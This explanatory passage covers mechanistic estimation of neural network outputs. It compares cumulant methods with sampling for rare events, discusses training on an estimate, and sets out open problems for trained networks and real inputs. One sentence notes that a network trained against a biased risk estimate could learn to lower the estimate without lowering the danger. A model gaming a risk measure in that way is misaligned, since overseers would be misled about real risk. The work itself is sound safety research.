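Another contestant found that the covariance method's estimates for 32-layer networks were consistently slightly too large. Multiplying them by 0.992 cut the squared error about threefold, matching the accuracy of full third-order tracking with about one five-hundredth of the computation. The contestant found this factor by measurement, and nobody has derived it from the structure of the networks. Anyone using it must assume that a new network resembles those already measured, an assumption that mechanistic estimates are supposed to avoid.

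### Events too rare to sample

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's total exceeds 3, so the average output is the probability that it does. They used width 256, four hidden layers and K = 3, with a budget similar to that of 5,695 sampled runs.

When an event has a probability of about 1.8 in a million, 100 times lower than one in 5,695, a sampler detects it in only about 1 percent of attempts, and then overestimates its probability at least a hundredfold. The sampler's typical error is about ten times the true probability, so always estimating zero would be more accurate. The cumulant method's error was under 30 percent. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695, beyond which it did no better than estimating zero.

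These results are much stronger than the matching sampling principle requires. Wu and colleagues also measured the averages, variances and third-order cumulants of the final totals by sampling, then used them to extrapolate. This did better than an extrapolation that assumed a normal distribution, but worse than calculating the same statistics from the weights. Including the third-order cumulants helped in these wide, fairly shallow networks.

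### Training against an estimate

ARC's longer-term plan is to train networks to lower an estimated risk, so Wu and colleagues also tried training on an estimate. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. One version trained on the cumulant method's estimate, with K = 2, of the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The other used ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took a similar number of operations per step.

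Both versions learned, but training on the estimate was slightly less efficient. One possible reason is that the method is reliable only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors at different steps are unrelated and tend to cancel, whereas a biased estimate can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step. A persistent bias would be a serious problem when training against a rare danger, because the network could learn to lower the estimate without lowering the danger as much.

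### Trained networks

The cumulant method works because random weights keep each layer close to a normal distribution. ARC expects specific higher-order relations to matter much more in trained networks. Suppose three neurons each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and their product is always +1. Their averages are 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so a description with K = 2 does not capture the relation. If a later part of the network produced a harmful output whenever the product was −1, presuming independence would give that product a probability of one half, when its true probability is zero.

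Tracking every third-order cumulant would reveal the relation, but a layer with 10,000 neurons has more than 160 billion of them. ARC hopes that advice, updated after each training step, can specify which ones to track. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step. It expects the updating to be much harder.

One proposal is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution that the trained weights could plausibly have come from, so that the estimator can treat them as random draws from it. ARC doesn't think this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights, and the structure that matters might appear only in the result.

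Results on trained networks are much more limited. In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported progress towards matching sampling for trained two-layer MLPs. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but did not fully understand it. Parulekar and Liu studied far larger transformers, but their method measures activations on sampled inputs instead of deriving them from the weights.

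Real inputs cause a separate difficulty because nobody has a formula for the distribution of text or photographs. Wu and colleagues started from a normal distribution whose cumulants they knew exactly. They note that in a 2022 paper, Fischer and colleagues trained small networks on data such as images of handwritten digits, using the cumulants of the inputs in each category, mainly the averages and covariances. Extending the higher-order method to input distributions that people can only sample from remains an open problem.
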